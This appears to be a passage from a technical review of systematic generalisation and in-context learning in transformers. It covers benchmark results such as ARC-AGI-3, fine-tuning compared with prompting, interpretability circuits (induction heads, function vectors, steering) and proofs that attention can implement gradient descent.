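| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Efficiency on a new game is harder to fake than a correct answer, because a player who has not understood the rules wastes moves. The foundation compared the number of actions Astra took on each level with the median for people who completed it, from a group of about 500 members of the public. At maximum effort, with its reasoning preserved, Astra needed fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

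Astra also wrote notes in a shorthand it devised for each game. One plan read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 stand for coloured mechanisms. This notation has operations that apply to different objects, the kind of structure Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind. But the symbols are in the text that the network reads and writes, and they don't show what form the rules take inside the network.

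Astra's high scores on ARC tasks undercut one of Eponon and colleagues' supporting arguments, that the persistent difficulty of these tasks for large neural networks was precisely what their analysis predicted. They could still argue, following Aizawa, that nothing in the architecture guarantees this success, and the scores do not settle that question. Astra also carried out long plans whose steps depended on one another, which makes it hard to treat compounding errors as a firm limit on what such systems can do.

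ARC-AGI-3 tests rule inference well but systematicity only loosely. Nobody has published which combinations of game rules appeared in Astra's training, and the games were not designed to hold out particular combinations of familiar parts. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world, and does not claim that Astra has general human-level intelligence.

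### Learning an invented language from the prompt

In 2023, Lake and Baroni gave GPT-4 the study examples of their invented language, and its accuracy depended heavily on the order of the examples. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with languages that have grammar but no meaning. Each model was given up to 1,024 strings and then tested on telling new grammatical strings from ungrammatical ones.

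Their grammars build strings of symbols in layers. In one of them, an A12 phrase is "9 8 7" or "8 7", an A11 phrase is "6 5" or "6 4 5", and an A10 phrase is "3 1" or "1 2 3". A larger phrase, A14, consists of one of each, with A12 always last, so "6 5 3 1 8 7" is a correct A14 but "6 5 3 1 7 8" is not. Still larger phrases combine these until they make a complete string.

The researchers compared teaching the language by putting strings in the prompt with teaching it by fine-tuning, which changes an existing model's weights by training it further on new data. A model passed the test if it gave grammatical strings a higher probability than ungrammatical ones. Many of the ungrammatical strings were only a few edits away from a grammatical one, which made the test stricter. Comparing the probabilities of grammatical strings alone would have been misleading, because models differ in how much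 probability they give to any unusual string.

The study tested 18 open models dating from 2022 to 2024, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. Models generally learned the language better through fine-tuning than from the prompt, though a few did almost as well from the prompt. Larger models learned better in context, while size made little difference to fine-tuning. In-context learning also depended on which symbols the language used, even when the grammar was the same. The choice of symbols would not affect a learner that had extracted only the grammar, just as the colour a word stood for should not have affected Goodale and Mascarenhas's model.

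The models were also tested on languages that differed from the one they had learned. Both methods did equally well, but only when the new language was close to the old one. This is evidence of limited generalisation in fairly small, older models, and it can't be extended to the leading models of late 2026. The task also tests a different skill from following instructions in an invented language, because its strings have no meanings to combine.

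### The same facts in context and in the weights

Fine-tuning can also teach a model new facts, but the model often cannot use them as well as it could if they were in the prompt. A model fine-tuned on "B's mother is A" may be unable to say who A's son is, a failure known as the reversal curse. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of learning by giving Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, the same information through fine-tuning or in the prompt, then testing what it could infer.

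The first dataset describes fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of an invented film. After fine-tuning on sentences that put the name first, the model almost never chose the correct name for a description. It always preferred names it had been trained to produce after descriptions. With the whole dataset in its prompt, the model was nearly perfect.

Other datasets used nonsense words so that the model could not rely on what it already knew. One had 100 comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" and tested whether the model preferred the correct reversal, "glon are less dangerous than femp". Another had 69 pairs of statements like "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon", which together imply that all troff are yomp. In-context learning did better on both datasets, though its advantage was smaller on the reversals.

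The largest dataset had 2,200 short articles about 110 invented categories, modelled on real ones. One article might say that gruds are abmes and another that abmes are rony, mirroring the facts that dogs are mammals and mammals are warm-blooded. The model read only about an eighth of the articles in context, because longer prompts worsened its performance and the articles repeated many facts. In-context learning still did better than fine-tuning on reversals and on conclusions that combined two facts. Fine-tuning did better than chance on the reversals this time, possibly because other facts in the articles pointed to the same answers.

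Both methods had difficulty with categories for which the articles gave only the parent category, so that the model had to infer everything that followed from it. In-context learning improved the results only slightly. The task is a little like that of Evans's speaker on hearing a new name, except that the model has to judge what is true of the new category, not only understand sentences about it.

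Lampinen and colleagues also ran a preliminary test on a procedure that rewrites expressions in a way similar to differentiation. The model saw some combinations of the rules and had to apply others. In-context learning again did better than fine-tuning, especially with few examples. This is the closest of their tests to compositional generalisation as SCAN and COGS measure it.

The researchers largely removed the disadvantage of fine-tuning by letting the model learn from its own inferences. They prompted it to rephrase and reverse each statement and to draw conclusions that link different articles, then added the results to the training data. Fine-tuning on this larger set often did better than in-context learning. The model could evidently draw the inferences, but ordinary fine-tuning did not make it do so. In terms of the coverage principle, the additions let the training data cover what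 the test required.

These results seem to conflict with those of Chan and Dasgupta's team, whose small transformers followed a rule when they used information stored in their weights but went by similarity when they used information given in context. But those networks had not practised using rules in context, while Gemini had trained on a great deal of text in which later sentences follow from earlier ones. Ghosh and colleagues' results differ because recognising the patterns of a new grammar requires many examples and no inference from one fact to another, so in-context learning had less of an advantage. Neither method is better in general, since the results also depend on the type of task.

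### What a score depends on

A test question may have appeared in a model's training data, or the starting name and the answer may have appeared there together, as with Scarlett Johansson and the United States. Ghosh and colleagues found signs of contamination in a widely used dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Fine-tuning generalised better than in-context learning on that dataset but not on their invented languages. Writing new questions helps only temporarily, since they can end up in the training data of later models once published. Subramani left the answers out of his post on a public forum for this reason.

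The format of a test can change a score more than the choice of model. With low reasoning effort, Astra scored 17.5% or 98.0% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness. A model that fails in one format may therefore have the ability being tested but be unable to use it in that format. This makes any single failure, including the 2023 failures on multiplication, weak evidence that a model lacks the ability.

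Tools complicate matters in the other direction. In a separate experiment on ARC-AGI-3, Astra could write and run programs. In a maze game with guards, it began with a program for navigation, then added rules for combat and a model of the moving patrols. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a system called Tycho, which builds an executable model of each game and scored 100% on the public set in July 2026. The model still has to discover the rules and write them down correctly, but the program then applies them in every combination without error. ARC Prize therefore treats such scores as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

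A model that writes out a chain of thought can take the steps one at a time, each in a new pass through the network. Forbidding this, as Subramani did, makes sense when testing what a single pass can do. There is less reason to forbid it when testing whether the whole system generalises systematically, since Lake and Baroni's participants also had time to think and could look back at the study examples. Both tests are sensible, but a model that fails the first may still pass the second. However, *Omanic* (2026) found that written steps helped less as a model got more of the single facts wrong, and had almost no effect when it got three wrong.

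A model's reasoning steps could show whether it applied the rules, but ARC Prize cannot see the reasoning preserved by the harness in which Astra scored 99.9%. Pruthi and colleagues found small models that reached correct answers after incorrect steps, so a high score alone does not show how a model reached its answers.

### Learned rules or wider coverage

The improvement from GPT-4 to Astra may mean that the newer models have learned general procedures for finding and combining rules. Alternatively, their training data may be so much larger and more varied that fewer tests fall outside it.

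Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are the best evidence that it does more than match new problems to familiar ones. The games were new, the scores come from a set that is not fully public, and Astra needed fewer actions than most people. A model that only matched each game to a similar one would presumably waste moves wherever the two differed. Astra's notes also contain rules and plans specific to each game.

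Subramani's questions fit the second explanation better. A person who can find the capital farthest down the Danube and knows that Einstein was born in Ulm can easily combine the two, but Astra's accuracy fell from 62% to 20% when it had to combine such facts. Both models also scored 0% in 20 attempts at a cipher in which one solved example shows the rule. Each letter of the message is the average of two letters in the code, so "oy", the 15th and 25th letters, stands for the 20th, "t". But the models had to answer immediately in both tests. Limited depth in a single pass could therefore explain the results just as well as limited coverage, since a model can have a general rule but too few layers to apply it five times.

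The two explanations are also partly compatible, because wider coverage may be how a network comes to learn a rule. Moisio and colleagues found that more variety in the training data led a small transformer to treat different kinds of noun phrase as interchangeable, and Raventós and colleagues found that training on enough different tasks led a network to learn a general method. The explanations make different predictions about arrangements that are rare in training but made of parts the model has mastered. Willkomm and colleagues tested such an arrangement, f g f, and the model answered both halves of the query but failed on the whole. Researchers could run this test on a leading model, using new words and grammars, without knowing its training data. They would only need to confirm that the model can do the parts, then compare its accuracy on common and unusual combinations of them.

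## Circuits found inside trained transformers

A model that passes a test like f g f may not have applied the rules. To find out how it reached its answers, researchers study the network's activations and look for a circuit, a small set of components that together carry out one operation.

### How researchers look for a mechanism

The simplest method is to read attention patterns, the tables of weights that show which positions each head draws on. If a head at "loves" gives most of its weight to "girl", it may be linking verbs to their subjects. But the pattern shows only where the head gets its information, and later layers may not use that information.

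Researchers can also decode activations. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running vector at every position, and researchers can check what this vector encodes after any layer. Kobayashi and colleagues did this by training a linear decoder. The logit lens needs no training. It takes a vector from an earlier layer and applies the model's last step, which turns a vector into probabilities for the next token. Decoding can show that information is present, but the model may still be unable to use it, as Kobayashi and colleagues found.

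To test for cause, researchers change an activation and see whether the answer changes. In activation patching, they run the model on two inputs that differ in one respect. For example, the clean input might be "wib RED tol BLUE wib", which the model should continue with RED, and the corrupted one "zup RED tol BLUE wib", which gives it no reason to prefer RED. They copy one head's output from the clean run into the corrupted run and measure the head's indirect effect:

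$$\text{IE}=P(\text{RED}\mid\text{corrupted run, patched})-P(\text{RED}\mid\text{corrupted run})$$

If the patch raises the probability of RED from 0.2 to 0.9, the effect is 0.7, and the head evidently carries information that affects the answer. In the opposite test, ablation, researchers remove a head or replace its output with an average, then see what the model can no longer do. Ablation can miss a head's importance if other heads perform the same function.

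### Induction heads

An induction head completes the pattern "A B ... A" with B. It depends on another head in an earlier layer, and on "wib RED tol BLUE wib" the two work like this:

1. A previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and writes that token's identity into the vector. The vector at RED now records that "wib" came before it, and the vector at BLUE records that "tol" did.
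2. In a later layer, the induction head compares its query at the last "wib" with keys that encode what came before each token. The best match is at RED.
3. The induction head copies RED's identity into the vector at the last "wib", which makes RED more probable as the next token.

An induction head completes the pattern A B … A with B. A model needs this look-up to find a word's meaning in its study examples. It works for any A and B, even random tokens, so it resembles the structure-sensitive operations that Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind. But it can only repeat a continuation that is already in the input.

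Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, argued that induction heads might account for most in-context learning. They studied 34 transformers and measured how much better each predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this advantage grew abruptly early in training, from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats. At 0.4 nats, the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position, as a geometric average. Induction heads formed in the same short period. One-layer models never formed them and developed little in-context learning.

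Both changes might have had some other cause, so the researchers made induction easier and watched what happened. They let each head's key blend the current token with the previous one:

$$k'_j=\lambda k_j+(1-\lambda)k_{j-1}$$

Each head learns its own λ, a number between 0 and 1. This builds the previous-token step into every head, so one layer is enough for induction. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier in training than they had without this change. In small models with only attention layers, removing the induction heads after training eliminated almost all in-context learning.

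For large models, the evidence was mostly correlational, and Olsson and colleagues point out that other mechanisms that need two layers might form at the same time as induction heads. In a model with 13 billion parameters, they found induction heads that matched patterns more loosely. One attended to the corresponding word in a sentence's translation. Another worked on lines such as "April frog: 0" and "purple snake: 2", where the number depends on whether the line pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. From each new line, it gave about 65% of its attention to the correct earlier lines. This matching takes some abstraction, but the head relies on finding an earlier example of the same combination, so on its own it could not handle a combination missing from the input.

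### Function vectors

In many in-context tasks, the answer does not appear in the input, so the model cannot copy it. For example, given "hot: cold, big: small, wet:", the model has to produce "dry". In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) found that a few attention heads carry a summary of the task in such cases.

In "Function Vectors in Large Language Models", Todd et al. gave a model prompts containing ten correct examples of a task and calculated each attention head's average output at the last token. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompts no longer demonstrated the task, and replaced one head's output at a time with its average from the correct prompts. They kept the heads that did most to restore the right answer across many tasks, which were 10 of the 448 heads in the open model GPT-J. The sum of these heads' average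 outputs for a task is its function vector.

Adding this vector about a third of the way through the network made the model perform the task without examples. Averaged over six tasks, accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in the largest Llama 2 model. These figures count only questions that the models could answer when given ten examples. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. With the prompt "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", the antonym vector raised the share of GPT-J's completions containing the opposite of x from 0.3% to 67.7%.

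Todd and colleagues also tested whether function vectors could be combined. Given a list of countries, one task is to copy the first, another is to copy the last, and a third is to name the capital of the first. Adding and subtracting their vectors should give a vector for the capital of the last:

$$v_{\text{last capital}}=v_{\text{first capital}}+v_{\text{last copy}}-v_{\text{first copy}}$$

The table gives GPT-J's accuracy on four tasks of this kind, each applied to the last word in a list.

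| Task for the last word | Ten examples in the prompt | Its own function vector | Combined vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the capital city | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| Give the first letter as a capital | 75% | 76% | 95% |
| Give the plural | 90% | 28% | 29% |
| Translate into French | 45% | 16% | 6% |

The combined vector sometimes did better than a prompt with ten examples, but it failed on tasks the model could otherwise do. Todd and colleagues suggest that combination works when choosing a word and transforming it depend on separate mechanisms. The results are too uneven to show that the model itself builds complex tasks by adding vectors.

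In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with the heads that carry function vectors in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The top 2% of heads of each type did not overlap in seven of the models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. Removing the function-vector heads sharply reduced accuracy on tasks with ten solved examples. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the induction heads that were not also function-vector heads did about as little damage as removing random heads.

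By Olsson and colleagues' measure, however, removing induction heads from most of the larger models harmed the prediction of late tokens more than removing function-vector heads did. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt's result also follows partly from their method, because they identified function-vector heads by their effect on tasks with solved examples, though they tested the removals on different tasks.

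In the seven models with saved training checkpoints, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads began as induction heads, but no head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that the simpler induction mechanism helps the network learn the more complex function-vector mechanism.

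### Steering a model without finding its mechanism

A function vector is not necessarily how the model represents a task, because an intervention can work without reproducing what the model normally does. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) show this in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, using a case in which they knew exactly what should happen.

Researchers trained language models with 7 billion parameters to follow a series of moves and write down the current state after each one. Part of the state depends on the order of the moves. They then altered the vector at a written state so that it encoded a different state, leaving the text unchanged. If the model computes from that vector, it should apply the next move to the altered state. Alibaba's Qwen model did so 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% after random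 edits of the same kind. When the researchers changed the next move, the answer changed to match. This is good evidence that the model stores a state and applies an operation to it.

Function vectors failed a similar test. Shih and colleagues used one to make Qwen put verbs into the past tense and another to make a Llama model translate into Spanish. If the vector recreates the model's normal activation, copying that activation from a run with correct examples should work too. Copying it at only one layer produced less than 2% of the gain from copying it at that layer and all later ones. The vectors that worked were 77 times as large as the typical natural difference between runs in Qwen and 26 times as large in Llama. Scaled down to the natural size, they had little effect. The study covers only two tasks, chosen because steering worked well on them, so it doesn't establish how often this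 happens.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) compared steering and decoding across 12 tasks and six models. In 10 of the 72 task-model combinations, a function vector produced correct answers more than 10% of the time even though the logit lens could not find the answer at any layer of the unsteered model. The reverse happened in only three. A more flexible decoder found the answer in five of the ten cases. Failure to decode something is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks it.

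### A circuit for applying a new function

In *Circuit explained*, Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026) come closest to explaining meta-learned composition. They trained a transformer with two encoder layers and two decoder layers on 10,000 episodes in the style of Lake and Baroni's, and it got 94% of new episodes right. Each query applied a function from the study examples to new arguments.

Suppose the study examples show that "dax" is RED, "wif" is GREEN and "lug" is BLUE, and that "wif blicket dax" gives GREEN RED GREEN. The query is "lug blicket wif". The circuit that Tang and colleagues describe works in three stages:

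1. **Unbind.** Each colour in the output GREEN RED GREEN attends to the word it came from and picks up that word's position. GREEN came from the first word and RED from the third, so the output becomes the pattern 1, 3, 1.
2. **Rebind.** The words "lug" and "wif" in the study examples attend to their copies in the query and pick up their positions there. The colours then attend to their words, so BLUE gets position 1 and GREEN gets position 3.
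3. **Produce.** The decoder reads the pattern one step at a time and outputs the colour with the matching position, giving BLUE GREEN BLUE.

The circuit keeps a word's identity separate from its position, much as a symbolic system keeps a variable separate from its value. It does not need to represent what "blicket" means. Linear decoders could not identify the function from any activation in the network, which suggests that the network does not use function vectors for this task.

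To check that the network uses the positions, Tang and colleagues swapped the position information of the two query words at the start of the rebinding stage. As predicted, the head that chooses the output then attended to the wrong colour, while random shuffles had no such effect. The network's accuracy fell only from 94% to 76%, because other heads do some of the same work. Tang and colleagues found a similar circuit in a second network trained on functions with up to five arguments.

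However, the circuit works only when the function word comes second. Moving it to the front ("blicket lug wif") reduced accuracy to chance. Willkomm and colleagues had seen the same kind of failure in larger networks of this type. The circuit also has no step that determines which of two functions applies first, which their f g f test required. A mechanism for one operation falls well short of the explicit grammar that they would count as grammar-level evidence.

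### Symbols that change meaning

Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, studied a task in which the model has to work out relations between symbols instead of applying a function shown to it. Each sequence contains up to 200 facts such as "kb=i", meaning that combining k with b gives i. The facts come from groups, which are sets with a rule for combining any two members to get a third, such as adding hours on a clock. Each letter's meaning changes from one sequence to the next, so the network cannot store it in its weights. A four-layer transformer learned to answer queries almost perfectly, even when the answer was not in the input, and did the same on unfamiliar groups with eight members.

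Apart from copying an identical fact, the researchers isolated three mechanisms:

- **Commutative copying.** To answer "kc=", the network finds "ck=f" and copies f. A single head does most of this, and it copies the answer even in groups where reversing the order changes the result.
- **Identity recognition.** If "dc=c" is in the input, d must be the element that changes nothing, so "dp=" must give p. One head raises the scores of both letters in the query, and another lowers the score of the known identity.
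- **Cancellation.** Combining a letter with different partners must give different results. If a group contains only p, q and r, and the input includes "qp=q" and "qq=r", then "qr=" must give p. The network tracks which letters belong to the group and rules out those already used.

These mechanisms are systematic in one sense, because they work whichever letters fill the roles. But the network did much worse when the only way to answer was to chain facts together. For example, if "ab=y", "xa=f" and "fb=z", then xy must equal z, because x(ab) = (xa)b in any group. The network was right in only about 60% of such cases, compared with 97–100% on tests of the other mechanisms with the same number of facts. It also learned chaining last. Of all these skills, chaining most resembles combining several rules in one query.

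### One addition module for numbers and variables

Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, found a circuit that combines two different operations. Their transformer has two layers with one attention head each. It reads assignments such as "c=1, b=17, a=42" and adds two numbers, two variables or one of each, modulo 59. The researchers held about 30% of the number pairs out of training in every form, so if 1 + 3 was missing, c + 3 was also missing whenever c was 1. They also never showed certain variables on one side of the plus sign during training. The trained model scored over 99% on both kinds of held-out case.

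The look-up works much like an induction head. In the first layer, each assigned number picks up the name of its variable, and the final position picks up the names in the sum. In the second layer, the final position attends to the numbers whose variable names match. The rest of the second layer then adds the two numbers, using the same components whether the numbers came from variables or appeared directly. When the researchers isolated this addition module and tested it on every pair of numbers, it was 99.94% accurate.

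The network first learned to add plain numbers, then learned to reuse the same module for variables by sending it their values. But look-up always comes before addition. Ramesh and colleagues' argument suggests that a task needing both orders might require a second copy of one of the operations.

Even this success became systematic only late in training. Until then, the network failed completely on sums of two variables with b on the right, a position where b had never appeared, although it handled other variables there.

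### The two-step circuit for stored facts

The circuits above read the relevant facts or rules from the input. Combining facts stored in the weights seems to be harder. To answer "When was Barack's wife born?" without writing out the intermediate step, a model has to retrieve Michelle and then her year of birth. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024), by Boshi Wang and colleagues, helped explain why this often fails. An ordinary transformer retrieves Michelle in its early layers, but its later layers have not learned to use that result to look up another fact.

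Transformers that reuse the same weights in successive layers, as Subramani suspects GPT-6 Astra does, can avoid this, but they may need very long training. In grokking, a network starts to answer new cases correctly long after it has fitted its training data. Researchers had linked this change to a two-step circuit that recovers the connecting fact (Michelle) in the middle layers and then uses it to find the answer.

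In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how general this circuit is in weight-sharing transformers. They generated 40,000 facts about 2,000 invented entities and trained a network on all of them, together with two-step questions about 95% of the facts. The network fitted the training data after about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000 steps it began to recover the right connecting entity for questions about the other 5%, but its accuracy on those questions levelled off only after about a million steps.

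When training included two-step questions with each of these facts in both positions, the same path formed within 300,000 steps. He and colleagues conclude that grokking gradually brings rarely used facts into a path the network had already built, rather than adding a new way of reasoning.

Accuracy can improve late in training without the circuit having formed. When the extra questions used these facts only in the second step, accuracy still rose late, but the logit lens did not find the correct connecting entity in the middle layers. Nadaf's results are a reason for caution, because the entity could have been present in a form that the logit lens misses. But this network also behaved differently afterwards, memorising new facts without learning to combine them with old ones.

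Even the networks that had the circuit could only partly apply it to new facts. He and colleagues taught them 2,000 new facts and then asked two-step questions. When the new fact came first, the networks could often combine it with an old one immediately. When it came second, they recovered the right connecting entity but failed to give the answer, and they needed much more training or many more examples to close the gap. A person who knows how to combine two facts can use a newly learned one in either position.

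## How attention can carry out a learning algorithm

Researchers found the circuits above by analysing trained networks. Theorists often start instead with a learning algorithm they already understand and ask whether attention can compute it. Most of them study linear regression, with its hidden list of numbers, w. Statisticians have long known the best methods for this problem, so theorists can compare what a transformer does with those methods.

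### Matching least squares

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained a transformer with 12 layers and 9.5 million parameters on random linear regression problems. Each problem had a new w of 20 numbers, and the answers contained no noise. They compared it with least squares, which chooses the w with the smallest total squared error on the study examples and can recover w exactly from 20 of them. On a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1, the transformer's error was 0.02 with 20 examples and 0.0006 with 40.

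The network had not simply stored its training problems. It was trained on 32 million versions of w, but even the best match among them would give an error of about 0.2 on a new problem. A network trained on only 10,000 versions did about as well, although the best match among those would give an error of about 0.5. With far fewer training tasks, a network can rely on stored ones instead, as Raventós and colleagues found when they measured the task-diversity threshold.

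The transformer also did far better than a method that estimates w by averaging the products yᵢxᵢ over the examples. That method is a single step of gradient descent, so the transformer's computation amounted to more than one step.

### One gradient step in one layer

Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges the parameters in the direction that reduces the error fastest. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that attention can carry out the same procedure on a much smaller model, whose only parameters are the numbers in w. The transformer's own weights do not change.

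The small model's error on N study examples is half the average squared difference between its predictions and the answers:

$$L(w)=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(w\cdot x_i-y_i)^2$$

One step of gradient descent, with a learning rate η that sets the size of the step, changes w to

$$w-\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(w\cdot x_i-y_i)\,x_i$$

If w starts at zero, the term w·xᵢ disappears, and the new w is η times the average of the products yᵢxᵢ. The prediction for the query input x_q is the dot product of this new w with x_q:

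$$\hat y=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i\,(x_i\cdot x_q)$$

An attention head without the softmax, known as linear attention, computes a sum of the same form, with the dot products directly weighting the values. If the keys are the inputs xᵢ, the values are the answers yᵢ, the attention query is x_q, and the head's output weights multiply the total by η/N, one layer of linear attention gives exactly the prediction above.

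Suppose the study examples are x = (1, 0) with y = 2 and x = (0, 1) with y = 3, the query input is (1, 1), and η is 1. The true w is (2, 3), so the right answer is 5. Both dot products with the query input are 1, so the first layer gives (2 + 3)/2 = 2.5.

A second layer can take a second step because the first layer also changes the study examples. It subtracts from each answer the part that the small model already predicts:

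$$y_j\;\leftarrow\;y_j-\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i\,(x_i\cdot x_j)$$

The remainder is the residual, the small model's error on that example. The gradient at the new w depends on the examples only through their inputs and these residuals, so the next layer can repeat the calculation on the residuals and add the result to the prediction. The table shows the example through three layers.

| After layer | Residual of first example | Residual of second example | Prediction |
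|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 3.75 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 4.375 |

The network never writes w down. It stores the small model's progress in the changing answers. (In von Oswald and colleagues' version, the query's own position goes through the same subtraction, starting from zero. It ends up holding minus the prediction, and a final step flips the sign.)

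The learning rate is part of the transformer's weights, so training must set it to a value that works for typical inputs. With η = 2, a single layer predicts 5 in the example above. But if the two study inputs were twice as long, with answers 4 and 6, the same layer would estimate w as (8, 12) and predict 20 instead of 5.

### Whether training finds this solution

A construction like this proves only that suitable weights exist. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore trained a single layer of linear attention on random problems with ten examples of ten numbers each, then compared its weights with their hand-built ones. After a simple rescaling, the two sets of weights looked the same. A layer using the average of the two sets had the same error as either.

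When the researchers made the inputs larger than those in training, the errors of the trained layer and of gradient descent grew rapidly and by the same amount. This is better evidence that the layer had learned gradient descent than agreement on inputs like those in training, where two different methods could easily give the same answers.

The match was less direct in deeper networks. Trained networks with several layers made better predictions than the same number of ordinary gradient steps. Von Oswald and colleagues reproduced their behaviour with a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step, shrinking the directions in which they vary most. When the network had five layers with different weights, they had to tune two numbers per layer, and averaging the trained and hand-built weights now increased the error. The variant describes the predictions of these networks well, but the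 evidence that their weights implement it is weaker.

Von Oswald and colleagues connect their result to mesa-optimisation, a term Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019 for when a trained model runs its own optimisation process. The optimiser in this case is very limited and fits a list of numbers to the examples in its input.

### Softmax, separate tokens and curved functions

Leaving out the softmax changes the design substantially, because a head with the softmax can only take a weighted average of the values. In the earlier example, the right answer for the query input (−1, −1) is −5, and linear attention gives −2.5. A softmax head with the same keys and values scores the two examples equally, so it gives the average of their values, +2.5.

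Von Oswald and colleagues found that a single softmax head could not match gradient descent, but that two heads came much closer. For a small score s, the exponential of s is roughly 1 + s and the exponential of −s is roughly 1 − s, so subtracting one head's output from the other's cancels the 1 and leaves a term proportional to s. The trained weights showed almost exactly this cancellation. The approximation needs small scores and leaves out how the softmax's division by the total varies with the input. The two-headed layer still had trouble reaching the error of gradient descent, and layer normalisation, a rescaling step in standard transformers, made the match worse.

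*Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) argues that softmax transformers may learn to classify in context by kernel gradient descent. This version of the algorithm replaces the plain dot product with another measure of how similar two inputs are.

The construction also differs from ordinary transformers in putting each x and its y in one token, whereas in text an input and its answer are separate tokens. A first layer can fix this by copying each answer to the position of its input, much as a previous-token head copies information that an induction head then uses. When von Oswald and colleagues trained a two-layer network on separate tokens, it matched one step of gradient descent, not two, which is consistent with the first layer being used for copying. Training took about ten times as long and worked only with a softmax in the first layer.

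Linear regression is also too simple to account for what language models do in context. But the feed-forward part of each layer, which processes each position separately, can turn x into a list of features, m(x), before attention acts. Gradient descent on a linear model of these features then gives predictions that need not be linear in x. Von Oswald and colleagues tested this on sine waves with random heights and starting points, using ten examples of each. The trained transformer's predictions closely resembled those of a network trained to do well after one gradient step on its last layer.

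### Several algorithms for the same problem

At about the same time, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, constructed transformer weights that take a gradient step on a single example, and others that compute ridge regression. The formula for ridge regression contains the inverse of a matrix built from all the examples. When an example is added, a formula from 1950 gives the new inverse from the old one using multiplication and division, which transformer layers can do. If x has d numbers, the gradient step needs internal vectors whose length grows in proportion to d, while ridge regression needs vectors whose length grows in proportion to d².

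They then trained ordinary softmax transformers to see which method each would resemble. With eight numbers in w, a 16-layer network agreed closely with least squares, even with fewer than eight examples, when many versions of w fit perfectly. For example, if the only example is x = (1, 1) with y = 2, then (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) all fit. Least squares conventionally picks the version closest to zero, (1, 1), and the transformer's predictions implied the same choice. This choice is sensible because w was drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero in the training problems, which makes versions closer to zero more probable.

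When the researchers added noise to the answers, ridge regression became the best method. Its ideal penalty on large values of w is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the numbers in w. The researchers tried several combinations of the two variances, and each time the ideal penalty was the one that best described the transformer.

Smaller networks used cruder methods. One-layer networks were closest to a single gradient step, though the match was poor. Networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more were closest to least squares. The networks also needed much shorter internal vectors than expected from the ridge construction, so they had probably found a more compact method.

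Akyürek and colleagues also looked for the algorithm's intermediate results. They could decode the sum of the products yᵢxᵢ from about layer 7 of a 16-layer network and the least-squares w from about layer 12, which is the order one would compute them in. But this required a nonlinear decoder, and Kobayashi and colleagues' experiment showed that decoding a quantity does not prove that the network uses it.

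### Proofs about training

Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, proved what the best weights for a single layer of linear attention compute when the training problems are random regressions. The answer is one step of gradient descent with a preconditioner, a matrix that gives each direction its own step size. The prediction is

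$$\hat y=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}y_j\,(x_j\cdot P x_q),\qquad P=N\,\big[(N+1)\Lambda+\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)\,I\big]^{-1}$$

Here N is the number of examples in each training prompt and M is the number in the test prompt. The matrix Λ records how much the inputs vary in each direction, tr(Λ) is the sum of those variances, and I is the identity matrix. Without the preconditioner P, the formula would be the crude method that Garg and colleagues' transformer outperformed.

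For example, suppose x has two components with variances of 4 and 0.25, and N is 10. The step sizes are 10/(44 + 4.25), or about 0.21, and 10/(2.75 + 4.25), or about 1.43. With very long training prompts, they would approach 0.25 and 4. The preconditioner therefore takes larger steps in directions where the inputs vary little, but shortens those steps when there are few examples.

Even if we know the best weights, training might not reach them, because it could get stuck at another low point of the training error. In *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023) proved that in the one-layer case, gradient flow reaches the best weights from a suitable random start. Gradient flow is an idealised form of training with infinitely many problems and infinitely small steps.

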